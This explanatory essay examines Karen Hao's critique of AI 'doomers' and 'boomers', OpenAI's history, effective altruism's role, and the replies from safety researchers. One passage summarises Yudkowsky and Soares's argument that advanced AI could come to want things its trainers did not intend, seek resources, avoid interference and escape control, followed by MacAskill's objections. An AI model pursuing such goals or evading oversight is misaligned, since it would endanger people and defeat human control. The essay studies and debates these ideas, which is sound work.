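# Karen Hao on AI "doomers" and "boomers", and how safety researchers have responded

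## The book, and what Hao means by "doomers" and "boomers"

Karen Hao is an American journalist who has reported on artificial intelligence since 2018. Her book *Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI*, published by Penguin Press in May 2025, combines a history of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, with an argument about the industry around it. In Silicon Valley slang, "doomers" are people in that industry who expect AI to overtake human beings and perhaps wipe them out, and "boomers" are those who expect it to make everyone rich. Hao argues that both camps share an unproven belief that has helped a few companies gather money, resources and political influence. Many of the people called "doomers" reject the label.

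### Hao's reporting on OpenAI

Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked briefly at a technology startup before becoming a journalist. She joined *MIT Technology Review* in 2018, and the following year her editor suggested a profile of OpenAI, which then presented itself as a research nonprofit. Hao told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that she got the assignment because the lab was just serious enough to profile but not serious enough to assign to the magazine's senior AI reporter.

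She spent three days in the office. At her first meeting, with the chief technology officer Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem when so many other problems were worth the money. She meant it as an easy opener. By her account, Brockman was silent for about twelve seconds. Staff also controlled whom she met and what she saw, which is normal for a company but odd for a nonprofit that advertised its openness.

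Hao's February 2020 profile, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, described a lab whose employees voted every year on when human-level AI would arrive, with half of them betting on some time within 15 years. After nearly three dozen interviews, she concluded that OpenAI talked of transparency and collaboration but was secretive, competitive and eager for funding in private. Coverage of the profile used religious language from the start. The Next Web, in *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), summarised it under a line about the "quasi-religious quality" of the company's charter.

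OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. Sam Altman, its chief executive, emailed his staff that the article was bad and would affect fundraising, but that a public fight would only bring the reporter more attention. Hao told Cadwalladr that she learned of the email later.

From 2019 on, Hao kept coming across companies from rich countries that went to poorer ones for cheap labour, or for data that local law barely protected. Facial recognition firms, for example, were collecting Black people's faces in South Africa. She wrote a series on "AI colonialism" for the magazine and later set out to tell the same story through OpenAI in her book. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Decolonizing the Future* that her research included 300 interviews with around 260 people, among them 90 current and former OpenAI insiders and 40 people from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the data-labelling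 firm Scale AI. Hao also had company memos and messages from Slack, the office chat program, according to Deck (2025) in *The True Threat of OpenAI*.

OpenAI invited Hao to interview employees at its headquarters, then withdrew the invitation. Altman didn't give her an interview either. The book's account of life inside the company therefore comes largely from people who spoke outside official channels. Ninety is a large number of such sources, and the documents help, but some of these people had taken sides in the quarrels they described. That matters more where Hao reports motives than where she reports events.

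The web page for Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* lists among the book's honours the National Book Critics Circle Award, the Los Angeles Times Book Award and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism. Hao has since corrected a figure for a data centre's water use that was far too high.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Definitions differ, and the differences are part of the dispute. OpenAI's definition, quoted in Australian Book Review, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This measures AI against human labour, and Hao concludes that a company with this goal is trying to automate people's jobs. Her more basic objection, in the Scientific American interview *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire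 of AI*, is that scientists have no consensus on what intelligence is, so the term AGI has no fixed meaning.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a world where humans survive forever under the rule of machines, or of a dictator armed with them. In her chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), Hao uses "existential" more narrowly, for outcomes in which everyone dies, and "catastrophic" for those in which most people do. She also explains "p(doom)", the insiders' shorthand for how likely a person thinks it is that AGI will end in either kind of disaster.

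AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including harm from systems that people can no longer control. A good deal of its money has come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Hao explains the movement through its favourite tool, expected value: multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. The tool gives great weight to remote disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and the total grows enormously once someone adds all the people who would otherwise have lived later. (Someone who puts the chance at one in ten has no need of this reasoning.)

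Effective altruists favour problems that are large, tractable and neglected. William MacAskill, a philosopher and cofounder of the movement, named three in a 2018 talk: global health, factory farming and existential risks. The movement's list of existential risks includes pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI. Hao cites estimates that funding for EA-backed AI safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years.

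Effective altruists had noticed Hao early. In a post on the movement's forum, *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, one of them asked whether anyone planned to respond to her 2020 profile of OpenAI, which the poster said had "painted a rather shady image" of the lab.

### Two camps, one bible

Hao did not invent the two labels. In *Gods and Demons* she presents them as nicknames for two movements. On one side stood effective altruism and the wider AI safety community. On the other was effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began largely as a joke at EA's expense and hardened into the conviction that people have a moral duty to advance technology as fast as they can. The doomers wanted to brake and the boomers wanted to floor the accelerator. ("Boomer" here has nothing to do with age.)

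When she speaks to the public, Hao defines the two groups by what they expect from AGI. In Democracy Now!'s May 2025 interview, *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she says boomers think AGI will bring utopia and doomers think it will destroy humanity.

Hao is interested in how much the two camps agree on. She writes in the chapter that both were "preaching from the same bible": they treated AGI as almost inevitable, focused on the distant future and claimed the moral authority to keep AI development in their own hands. On Democracy Now! she said that members of both camps believe AGI is possible and coming soon, and therefore conclude that they must control it themselves and not let the public do so.

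The "therefore" that links fear of AGI to a claim to control it fits some doomers much better than others. In Spokane Public Radio's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book 'Empire of AI'* (2025), Hao said that people who fear AI's power to destroy humanity want to "run fast to the finish line", so that no bad actor gets there before them. Yet she writes in her chapter that the safety community produced the most extreme views about slowing AI down or stopping it. She also mentions a position in between, speeding up AI's development while holding back its adoption, which she attributes to Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and cofounded its rival Anthropic. The founder of a company that builds AI in order to build it safely does move from fear of AGI to a claim to control it. A campaigner who wants nobody to build AGI may want a great deal of power over what others do, but does not claim to control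 AGI, or at least not in the same sense.

### People the labels blur

In the San Francisco world Hao describes, some people saw Anthropic as representing the doomers and OpenAI the boomers. Others thought the two sides were fighting over OpenAI itself, a nonprofit with doomer roots that boomers were pushing towards profit. OpenAI's safety staff were mostly on the doomer side, and worked for a company that was trying to build the technology they feared.

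The labels classify people by their beliefs, but Altman, the most powerful person in Hao's story, fits neither. Colleagues cited different moments when he had seemed to sympathise with each camp, and Hao told Scientific American that she finds it really hard to work out whether he believes any of it or has merely found it politically useful.

"Doomer" also covers people with no company to defend. The essay *Can Humanity Survive AI* uses it as one of several names for a loose community that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton resigned from a senior post at Google to speak more freely about the possibility that future systems could wipe out humanity. His resignation is hard to read as an attempt to keep the technology within a circle of believers.

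Some insiders have publicly criticized their employers. Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, reported on a letter in which current and former staff of the two labs warned about advanced AI. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. In his announcement, quoted by Solnit (2026) in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, he said that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He said executives toned down their fears for the press and voiced them in private. Coxon held a doomer's beliefs while helping to build the technology, but some people still took his resignation for a publicity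 stunt.

He can't speak for every executive, but his account is evidence against the cruder version of the argument, in which companies invent the danger to make their products sound powerful. Hao's version is more careful. She has described OpenAI employees whose voices quivered as they talked about AGI destroying humanity, and she doesn't suggest that they were acting.

Other researchers belong to neither camp. They study present harms, meaning the damage AI does now to data workers, artists, local water supplies and ordinary users. Hao is closest to this group. Deck describes how her work draws on scholarship on "data colonialism" and on AI ethics papers such as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of ever larger language models. When Scientific American asked whether she feared that AI might surpass people and take over, she replied that she does not believe it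 will develop agency. She therefore rejects a premise that many doomers and boomers share, so she is not a neutral judge between them. But on what to do next, she overlaps with the campaigners for a halt more than the labels suggest. She has cheered on protesters who have delayed data centres across the United States, and anyone who wanted to slow the race to AGI for fear of extinction would have reason to support those protests too.

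### The argument in three claims

Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires. In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, the book's prologue, she writes that they seize artists' work, personal data, land and water, exploit cheap labour, and justify this by the need to beat rival empires. She grants that they are not openly violent, as the old empires were. Empires also needed a civilising mission, and in her account the companies' mission is AGI. She told Hendrix that each company claims that it alone has the wisdom to bring humanity to heaven, and that its rivals may send everyone to hell.

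Her case about the doomers and boomers comes down to three claims:

- AGI is an article of faith, because no scientific evidence shows that anyone can build it.
- The faith concentrates power, because believers conclude that they must be the ones to build and control the technology.
- Fear of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI is already doing.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. AGI might be a sound forecast and still serve as an excuse for a few companies to grow enormous, and people might fear extinction for good reasons while neglecting Kenyan data workers. Hao's wording varies most on the claim about attention. In the Scientific American interview, she mainly contrasts present damage with the speculative *benefits* of AGI. Deck, reviewing her, goes further and says outright that nobody should discuss AI safety in terms of hypotheticals.

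Hao's claim about power depends little on anyone's sincerity, and an honest doomer in Altman's job would not satisfy her. She told Cadwalladr that readers sometimes focus on whether Altman is a bad man and whether a good one should replace him. She thinks this misses the point, because whoever holds the job makes decisions for billions of people who have no formal way to hold that person to account.

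Hao objects to what she calls the "scale-at-all-costs" approach to AI, the pursuit of ever larger models regardless of the resources they consume. "I'm not critiquing all AI development," she said on Democracy Now!. Her favourite counterexample is Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio station in New Zealand that wanted to transcribe its archive for people learning the language. The station first asked its community whether it wanted an AI tool at all, then explained what the recordings were for and asked for consent. Within days it had a couple of hundred hours of audio, enough for a working speech recognition model.

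She also praises AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, because it does one useful job and needed relatively few chips. The example is slightly awkward for her because AlphaFold came from DeepMind, whose stated purpose, as she told Hendrix, was already AGI before OpenAI turned that goal into a race.

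## Hao's claim that belief in AGI is a kind of faith

Hao's argument begins with the word "intelligence". In *We Are Being Gaslit By AI Companies*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO, she described the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth where a group of scientists gathered to found a new field. John McCarthy, an assistant professor there, had tried calling it "automata studies" the year before. Some of his colleagues disliked the name "artificial intelligence" because it tied the field to recreating human intelligence, which no science had defined. Hao says there is still no scientific definition, and she asks how anyone will know when the industry has reached its goal if nobody can define it.

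She also said that every attempt to measure and rank human intelligence has had nefarious motives. That goes too far. Alfred Binet designed the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help, though others soon used such tests to rank races. Her main point doesn't depend on this history.

### From a loose word to a belief

Hao argues that this vagueness lets companies define AGI as they please. By her account, Altman told Congress that AGI would cure cancer, solve climate change and end poverty, and told consumers it would be the most amazing digital assistant they would ever have. She says OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, its biggest early investor, defined AGI as a system that would generate $100 billion in revenue, though The Information, a technology news site, reported the figure as profits, a much higher bar. OpenAI's website uses the definition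 about economically valuable work. Hao thinks each version suits the people whose help the company needs at that moment.

She is just as suspicious of Altman's warnings. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. At the time, he was trying to persuade Elon Musk to cofound OpenAI, and Hao points out that the post's language closely matched Musk's.

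Believers expect to reach this vague goal, she says, because of a theory about the brain. Sutskever and his mentor Geoffrey Hinton think that brains are giant statistical models. The systems they build are statistical models too, so a big enough one should match a human brain and a bigger one should surpass it. Hao recalls a conference talk in which Sutskever showed a chart of species whose intelligence rose roughly in line with the size of their brains. She stresses that this is a hypothesis held by particular researchers, and that its critics find it very reductive. (Elephants have larger brains than people, so size can't be the whole story even among animals.)

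In the Democracy Now! interview, which the programme rebroadcast in July 2026, Hao said that she asks boomers and doomers all the time how AGI would lead to utopia or ruin, and that they cannot tell her. One boomer, a researcher, had told her with wide eyes that after AGI everything becomes perfect. She asked how it would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, but thought it might help the middle class. When she asked how, he said AGI would create trillions of dollars and "we" could hand out cash. Hao asked who would pay it and through what institution, and by her account his logic did not hold up.

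Hao said the doomers have the same problem. In her summary, they reason that human intelligence is computation, so enough data and computing power will eventually reproduce it. They believe people learn from each other slowly because they constantly misunderstand each other, whereas digital minds could share what they learn perfectly and improve very fast. Since no species has ever ruled over a superior one, they conclude that AI will come to rule people and may decide to get rid of them.

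This account has gaps, and the largest is that it doesn't explain why an AI would want to rule anybody. But it does describe how ruin might come about, which Hao says the doomers cannot do, and her boomer gave no comparable account.

Hao calls all this "quasi-religious", a term that conflates three claims: that the believers behave like a congregation, that "AGI" has no fixed meaning, and that no evidence supports the forecast. These claims need separate tests, because people who behave like a congregation can still make a correct forecast.

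### Life inside the congregation

Hao's reporting is strongest on how people at OpenAI behaved. She opens her book with a saying that Altman quoted on his blog in 2013, that the most successful people build religions. He added that the best way to do this seemed to be to build a company. Deck notes that the book describes two company retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden figure representing deceitful superintelligence. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) draws on another scene from the book, in which Sutskever told his team in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI and that entering it would be optional. A researcher who was present told Hao that Sutskever was one of a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture."

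Some of this is less mystical than it sounds. According to Business Insider, the figure represented "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, and Sutskever burned it to show OpenAI's commitment to building aligned AI. The gesture was odd for a leadership offsite, but its message was that staff should be careful. He wanted the bunker because he expected governments to want the technology. The word "rapture" came from a colleague describing his beliefs.

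Hao's explanation of where such beliefs come from is more damaging. She told Big Think in late 2025 that she had first taken the talk of utopia and extinction for rhetoric, but then met people who sincerely believed it. She had followed some OpenAI employees for years and seen their beliefs change dramatically after they joined, when everyone they talked to each day was clever, respected and convinced. She compared it to the science fiction novel *Dune*, as if people had invented a myth and then come to believe it themselves.

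If that is right, agreement among OpenAI's staff is weak evidence for AGI, since they may have picked up the belief from each other. But it doesn't show that the belief is false, or explain why people who never worked there, or who left to warn against the work, also hold it.

### An answer written to Cade Metz

Few people have replied directly to Hao about AGI, and no prominent safety researcher seems to have answered her on it by name. Tibor Dessewffy did reply, but as a reviewer of her book, in *Too early to tell*. He shares her alarm about the industry's present course but holds that the future form of AI is "anything but certain". That uncertainty counts against being sure either that AGI is coming or that it isn't. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) criticises the left as a whole for refusing to engage seriously with AI, but it is not a reply to Hao's book.

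Zack Davis gave the fullest answer to the comparison with religion in a letter to another journalist, Cade Metz of *The New York Times*, who was writing a book about the same circles. Davis is one of the "rationalists", a subculture that grew up around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s. He wrote to Metz in August 2025 and published the letter on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum.

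Davis pointed out that Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote about "spiritual machines", fits the idea of a techno-religion much better than Yudkowsky does. Yet Yudkowsky built a movement among the people behind the AI companies. Davis thought he succeeded because technical people found his style of reasoning credible. Davis admitted that in 2005, aged 17, he too had compared dreams of a technological paradise to religious stories of salvation. He now considers that comparison an educated layman's mistaken first reaction.

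Metz had said on a podcast that since nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want". Davis's main reply was that things a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen about seven times in ten, and that people can reason this way about events that have never happened, including AI catastrophes. Someone who thinks AGI is far off is also making a probabilistic argument. Davis objected to treating one side's argument as a leap of faith and the other side's as plain fact.

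This last point applies almost unchanged to Hao. The rest is less comfortable for Davis's own side, because nobody can test a forecast of human extinction over ten tries, and attaching a number to a guess can make it look more scientific than it is. Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, told Metz in October 2025 that Yudkowsky's reputation had grown faster than his record of correct predictions. Davis also listed people in the community who doubt that AGI is near. Unlike religious heretics, they remain in good standing. One of them, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, expects today's language models to level off and designs closer to the human brain to overtake them.

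### Forecasting something nobody has defined

Hao is right that the meaning of AGI shifts and that this is convenient for OpenAI. Some of her examples, such as the promise to cure cancer, are sales pitches that describe what a system might do for people, not what it is. The Microsoft clause is a more serious example because money and control depended on it.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by sticking to one definition of AGI. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten quoted a forecast that defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. The commenter offered a bet in which the forecaster would win $3,000 if right and lose $1,000 if wrong. The bet breaks even at a 25% chance, so anyone who believed the forecast should have been willing to consider it. The commenter also wondered whether plumbing counts as knowledge work under that definition.

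Even carefully defined milestones can produce inconsistent forecasts. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, they put the 50% mark at 2116. The 69-year gap supports Hao's suspicion that people in the field do not have one clear event in mind. It does not show that they are forecasting nothing, since people can disagree about a definition and still make meaningful predictions.

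### The argument for danger, written out

In September 2025, four months after Hao's book came out, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known statement of the doomers' case. Hao told Big Think that Yudkowsky's ideology was "not based on any scientific evidence".

Their argument doesn't need the brain to be a statistical machine, and it doesn't need an agreed definition of AGI. By intelligence they mean two abilities, predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. A chess program does both on a chessboard, and beats its programmer whatever either of them believes about neurons. The danger comes from a machine that does both far better than people do in the world at large. They get from there to extinction in roughly five steps:

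1. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and nobody can read in those numbers what it will do next.
2. Training on long, hard tasks rewards systems that plan, persist and get around obstacles. Such systems behave as though they want things.
3. What they come to want will differ from what their trainers intended. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food and to reproduce, and people invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.
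4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. Very few goals require humans to stay alive and free.
5. A system much more capable than humanity would win a conflict with it. People would also get only one try, because a method that controls weak systems has to work the first time on one that is strong enough to escape.

The two conclude from this that the world should stop building such systems. Sutskever had put the fourth step more gently in 2019, in remarks that the host of The Diary of a CEO read out to Hao. He said that people are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway.

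William MacAskill, the effective altruist, argued in a 2025 review of the book that its comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can to some extent inspect an AI, choose what it experiences and test it in advance, which evolution could not do with its creatures. He also objected to the jump from imperfect goals to deadly ones, since an AI could miss its makers' intentions in many ways without having goals that require killing everybody. He added that if abilities grow gradually, people can learn from weaker systems and use them to help control stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer part of this by arguing that good behaviour under supervision is little evidence of how a system will behave once it has outgrown its supervisors, though neither side can run the experiment that would settle the dispute.

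So Hao is mistaken if she thinks no doomer can say how AGI leads to disaster. Her complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss, because the argument depends heavily on its third and fifth steps, which the book supports largely by analogy.

### What had happened by late 2026

In May 2025 Hao said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could develop AGI. Later that year she told Scientific American that in a recent survey roughly 75 percent of long-standing researchers outside industry did not think we were on the path to AGI. The figure closely matches one from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which had asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Seventy-six percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The question covered only current approaches, so many of these sceptics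 may have believed that a different approach could succeed. And if sceptical researchers' opinions count as evidence, so do the opinions that Grace and colleagues collected.

By March 2026 Hao was making a more modest claim. On The Diary of a CEO, she called the statistical theory of the brain a hypothesis that science had not proved and that some researchers vehemently reject. This is easier to defend, because an unproven hypothesis may have plenty of evidence behind it. The host asked why the mechanism mattered if the systems could do the work. "Yes and no," she replied, saying it mattered because companies were taking data, building data centres and exploiting workers on the basis of their hypothesis. She then asked why anyone should want to build a duplicate of human beings at all, a question that would still apply if AGI were certain to arrive next year.

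In August 2026, Ajeet Mahale's *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability* introduced Hao as a cocreator of the AI Resist List, which collects grassroots movements that hold the industry to account. The project opposes the idea that the industry's future is inevitable. Someone can reject that idea and still think AGI is possible, as people who campaign to prevent AGI must do.

Other sceptics still made the stronger claim. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote in September that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that enlarging language models would not be nearly enough. He dismissed the hope that AI would program its own successors as an idea futurists had peddled since the 1960s. In *「超知能」近づく？* (roughly, "Is superintelligence getting closer?"),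 Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued that the mathematical breakthroughs companies had advertised that summer were less novel than they looked.

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer close to the safety movement, reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on November 23 that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers much as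 the determinant is, but without the minus signs. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. AI agents were also often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Claude is a general-purpose language model, the kind of system Hao criticises, not a specialised tool like AlphaFold. Anthropic and its rivals got this far by betting on scale and adding new training methods. Their progress shows that large statistical models can do original intellectual work at the highest level in at least some fields, though it doesn't prove that brains are statistical engines. "No scientific evidence" is therefore no longer a fair description of the case for AGI. Newport's point that nobody knows how to build superintelligence is also less reassuring than he intends,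 because developers built their present models without fully understanding how they work.

The evidence still has a large gap. Mathematics and programming suit machines because a proof checker or a test can mark each attempt right or wrong. Most office work can't be checked this way, and neither can running a country. This is partly why informed people still disagree about what comes next. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, because AI was speeding up AI research. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz thought that systems capable of all remote work might appear within a year if trends continued, but that they also might not. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published that same November, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) still distinguished AI safety from AI doom.

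The proofs make very capable machines more likely, but they add little to the rest of the doomers' argument. A machine that can settle the Riemann hypothesis might have dangerous or harmless goals, and the proof doesn't show which. The proofs support the boomers' argument even less. Hao's researcher expected AGI to create trillions of dollars and somebody to share them out, and the proofs give no evidence about who would do that.

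## Effective altruism, OpenAI's safety staff and the claim that their beliefs served the company

Hao's claim about power would stand even if AGI arrived next year. It rests on an inference she attributes to both boomers and doomers, that they must be the ones who control AGI because it is coming soon. That conclusion follows only if they also believe that someone else will build AGI if they hold back, and that they would handle it better than whoever did.

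Hao thinks AI companies present a rival as an evil empire. She said on The Diary Of A CEO that in OpenAI's early days the rival was Google, a corporation out for profit, and that now it is usually China. She said the prospect of catastrophe is part of the same story, because it lets the companies claim that things will go well only if they stay in charge.

### A formula for gathering power

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Near the end of the book, Hao calls this "a uniquely potent formula for consolidating resources" and names three ingredients. First, the mission brings talented people together around a grand ambition. Second, it attracts capital and helps to clear away regulation and dissent. Third, it is so vague that whoever runs the company can direct the people and the money however they like, much as Napoleon did with the motto of the French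 Revolution.

The technical writer Tom Johnson quotes much of this passage in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, along with Hao's list of what the mission has meant. In 2015 it meant a nonprofit that gave its research away. By 2016 Sutskever was telling his cofounders that it was totally OK not to share the science. Later the mission justified a company with capped profits, then selling access to a model while keeping the model private, then racing to release ChatGPT. By 2024 Altman was writing that a key part of it was offering people AI tools for free, "or at a great price".

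The list shows how broadly the mission can be interpreted, but not that the mission caused the changes. Johnson notes that OpenAI began with altruistic aims much like those Hao recommends in her last chapter, and that it compromised because data and computing power were so expensive. A company that needs billions of dollars will reinterpret almost any mission. Hao can answer that OpenAI needed billions only because it had decided to reach AGI by building ever larger models.

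### Musk, Altman and the top job

The earliest episode in Hao's case is Altman's 2015 blog post about superhuman AI, which she says echoed Musk in order to recruit him. Besides the similar wording, she cites an awkward aside in the post. Altman had until then talked about engineered viruses as the great danger, and in the aside he grants that a virus is more certain to happen but says AI is more likely to destroy everything. Hao interprets this as an attempt to reconcile his old fear with a new one for Musk's benefit.

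A more innocent explanation may be that Altman and Musk sounded alike because both had just read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the same danger. Musk had praised it, and Altman recommended it in the post.

What happened next is stronger evidence for Hao. By 2017 the founders had decided that they needed a for-profit arm. Emails from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, show that Sutskever and Brockman first chose Musk to run it. Hao's own sources told her that Altman then appealed to Brockman, an old friend, asking whether it was a little dangerous to put such a powerful technology in the hands of a famous man who might act erratically. Brockman changed his mind and then changed Sutskever's, and Musk left. The fear of AGI in the wrong hands helped Altman get the job, whether or not he shared it.

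In another email from the lawsuit, however, Sutskever told Musk and Altman in September 2017 that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Sutskever believed in AGI as firmly as anyone in Hao's book, and at that point he concluded that no single person should control it, though he still wanted OpenAI to build it.

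### The quarrel that produced Anthropic

In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a language model far larger than the one before. Dario Amodei, who led much of the research, fell out with Altman over how to commercialise it, and he and several colleagues left. They announced Anthropic the following year. In *Gods and Demons* Hao calls the split "The Divorce". She writes that the two sides disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei's group also felt that Altman had hidden things about the Microsoft deal and told people whatever would win their agreement. By her account, Amodei saw this as immoral behaviour that could endanger humanity.

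She adds a detail that does more for her argument than the quarrel itself. Much of what made OpenAI successful had begun as safety work:

- scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power
- code generation
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers

Together, these produced the language models that OpenAI sells. Many doomers came to feel that Altman had used their work for the opposite of what they wanted.

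This could happen even if everyone's beliefs were sincere. Researchers who wanted to study dangerous systems before anyone else built them ended up building them first. Anthropic's founders then did the same by starting a company. They entered a race they feared and used their reputation for caution to set themselves apart from OpenAI. Hao's inference fits them very well. They argue that careless people will build AGI anyway, so careful people should be at the front. That may be right, but each new lab founded on this reasoning gives the others another reason to hurry.

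### Effective altruism's money and people

Hao presents effective altruism as the movement that supplied this world with money, ideas and recruits. One of its best-known slogans was "earn to give". In a 2013 paper, MacAskill calculated that a graduate could do forty times as much good by getting rich and donating as by working for a charity. He assumed that the donor could fund two charity workers, that each would work somewhere ten times as cost-effective, and that half the good the graduate would have done at the charity would have happened anyway. The last assumption doubles the ratio from twenty to forty. Hao calls the numbers arbitrary.

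Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said MacAskill persuaded him over lunch to take up earning to give. In early 2022 he set up a fund that promised to give away between $100 million and $1 billion within the year. His companies also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

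The other large funder was Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, who cofounded Anthropic with her brother Dario.

Hao writes that effective altruists in Silicon Valley mostly worked, lived, partied and slept with one another, that the movement "indoctrinated" newcomers, and that allegations of sexual harassment and abuse grew. After FTX collapsed, many people dropped the label, but the friendships, the vocabulary and the worry about rogue AI survived.

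The overlaps are real, and they would trouble anyone who thinks overseers should be independent of the people they oversee. But the movement's spending on AI safety was small compared with the roughly $13 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI. The movement probably contributed more by supplying people. Hao notes that people on its online forums urged members to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind to steer the companies from inside. Some effective altruists criticize this more harshly than she does, and think the movement sped up the technology it feared by sending gifted people to the labs.

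### Altman's dismissal and return

Hao reconstructed Altman's dismissal in November 2023 from six or seven people who took part in the decision or had spoken to those who did. Sutskever first approached Helen Toner, an independent director with no financial stake in the company. He barely spoke at their first meeting because he was still working out whether he could trust her. He and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, later showed the independent directors emails and Slack messages. They said that Altman set teams against each other and that the trouble would not end while he was there. In an extract from the book quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever told directors that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI".

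That remark is almost exactly what Hao infers. It assumes that there will be a button and that somebody's finger should be on it. Hao told Democracy Now! that the dismissal grew out of the long fight between boomers and doomers, and the Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* likewise described a conflict between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw a chance of profit and prestige.

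Toner gave a plainer explanation for the firing. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that the four directors who fired Altman "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She said he had lied to other directors to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. Sutskever's testimony supports her. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, he confirmed writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Mowshowitz, commenting on a newspaper's account of the affair in *OpenAI #12*, wrote that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members were lying about what had happened. He also thought they had botched the firing. Directors of any company could fire a chief executive because they couldn't believe him, without holding any view about AGI.

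Belief mattered more in what followed. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. *The New York Times* reported that Toner had told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over. Within days, the same few people had considered both letting OpenAI die and handing it to Anthropic, though only the second would have been an attempt to control AGI.

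### The safety team leaves

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to work out how to control AI smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

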